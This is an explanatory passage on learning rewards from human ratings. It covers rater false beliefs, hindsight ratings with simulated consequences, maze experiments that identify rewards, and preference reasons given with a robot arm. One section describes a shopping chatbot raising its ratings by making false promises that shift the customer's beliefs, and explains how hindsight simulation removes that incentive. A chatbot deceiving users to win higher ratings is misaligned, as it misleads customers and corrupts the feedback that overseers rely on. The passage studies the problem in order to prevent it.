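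We will get Ruth's values wrong if she misstates the probability of a collapse. For example, if she says 10 per cent but acts on 20, we will think a collapse is twice as bad for her as it is. We can catch such errors by also asking how bad she finds a filmed collapse. That harm multiplied by her stated probability should equal the harm she expects from the unfinished clip. If it doesn't, at least one of the three measurements is wrong, or she doesn't combine probabilities and harms as we assumed.

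No trainer could ask about every belief that affects a judgment, since a rater watching a car may have beliefs about the brakes, the weather and the other drivers. Direct questions are most useful when a few beliefs matter much more than the rest.

### Rating after the outcome is known

Trainers can avoid asking for predictions by waiting until the consequences are known. But waiting would take too long for many tasks, and it would be wrong to let people come to harm to get their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate how each purchase turned out, and the ratings given afterward improved their shopping chatbot.

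They explain the advantage by comparing two averages of the customer's utility $U$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the customer believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is what the simulator assumes about it. A chatbot can raise the first average by making false promises, because these change $b$. The chatbot can't change $P$ this way if the simulator isn't given the conversation. Even if the simulator is wrong about televisions, lying about them doesn't raise the chatbot's rating.

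True utility still rose during training, instead of falling, even when the customers learned only some of the facts about the outcome, as real customers usually do. Full information brought their ratings closer to their true utility. Partial information also improved utility when the chatbots recommended restaurants or university courses. But because a language model gave the training ratings, the experiment doesn't show how well human raters respond to simulated consequences.

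Hindsight replaces the rater's beliefs about the future with the simulator's predictions, which can also be false. Suppose Ruth rates many finished crossings, and a simulator makes the bridge collapse in a fifth of them. Her average rating will reflect an expected harm of 2, as it did when she relied on her own mistaken belief. But her ratings of the individual clips still show that a collapse is worth −10 to her. A learner must keep these ratings, not just their average, to apply the true chance of 5 per cent later.

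Raters also can't take account of consequences that haven't appeared yet. A customer who learns that a television has the right resolution may still be wrong about how long it will last.

### Changing the environment

If one person acts in many different environments, fewer reward functions will fit everything they do. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of someone who always walks to square $x$ through square $y$. The person may value only $x$, or may value $y$ as well. New walls can force a choice between the squares. If the person goes to $y$ when it is four steps away and $x$ is eleven, we know that they value $y$, and roughly how much.

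Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set every transition probability needs very few experiments. The experimenter first gives the person direct choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Each remaining state then gets its own test, in which the person can stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ at which they are indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. One experiment can test all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only like

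$$\log\frac{d}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 experiments are enough.

Few experimenters have this much power, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a ten-by-ten maze. With a single maze, even the best of the standard analyses they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible was effective.

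However, these results assume that the person acts optimally in every environment, and so knows how each one works. The experiments remove the ambiguity about values that would remain even if all the person's beliefs were true. If a bridge has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing and Ruth takes the detour because she thinks the chance is 20 per cent, the experimenter will conclude that a collapse is at least 20 times as bad for her as the detour. More bridges won't help if she is wrong about all of them in the same way. Walls are a better choice than bridges because people can see where the walls are.

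### Asking for reasons

Raters can also say why they prefer a clip. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* with a simulated robot arm meant to pick up the larger of two cubes. In the training clips, the larger cube was always red, so a learner could predict every preference from colour alone. The researchers then swapped the colours.

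Their learner represents each clip and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", as a list of numbers. It splits the clip's list into a part that points in the same direction as the reason's list and a part that doesn't. It is trained to explain the preference entirely by the first part and to give the two clips equal scores on the second. The table shows how often different learners scored the correct clip higher after the swap, when they had learned one task in which the larger cube was red and another in which it was blue. The learner in the top row was trained on only one task at a time.

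| Learner | Picking up a cube | Placing a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one task | 54% | 83% |
| Comparisons from both tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Comparisons and reasons, without the split | 62% | 80% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with the split | 82% | 94% |

Reasons helped even when most comparisons lacked them. With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, the learner still ranked the right clip higher 78 per cent of the time in the picking task. But when the researchers trained on four tasks, the learner that used the split did slightly worse than the others on the cube-pulling task.

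The researchers generated both the preferences and the explanations, so no person gave any of these reasons. They acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or expensive to collect. The choice-blindness experiment suggests that some would also be false.

A rater's reasons correct the *learner's* mistake about which feature mattered, which is different from correcting the rater's own false belief. A rater who says "because the bridge is dangerous" hasn't told us whether they think a collapse is likely or would be terrible. People also often give a means to an end as their reason. In another of the experiments, one reason was that the robot "keeps a firm grasp while steering toward the goal". A firm grasp is useful because the robot might otherwise drop the object, but a learner that ties the reward to the stated reason would reward the grasp for its own sake. A chess rater who says "because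 it took the queen" would cause the same problem, so the trainer should also ask whether taking the queen would still be good if the agent then lost.
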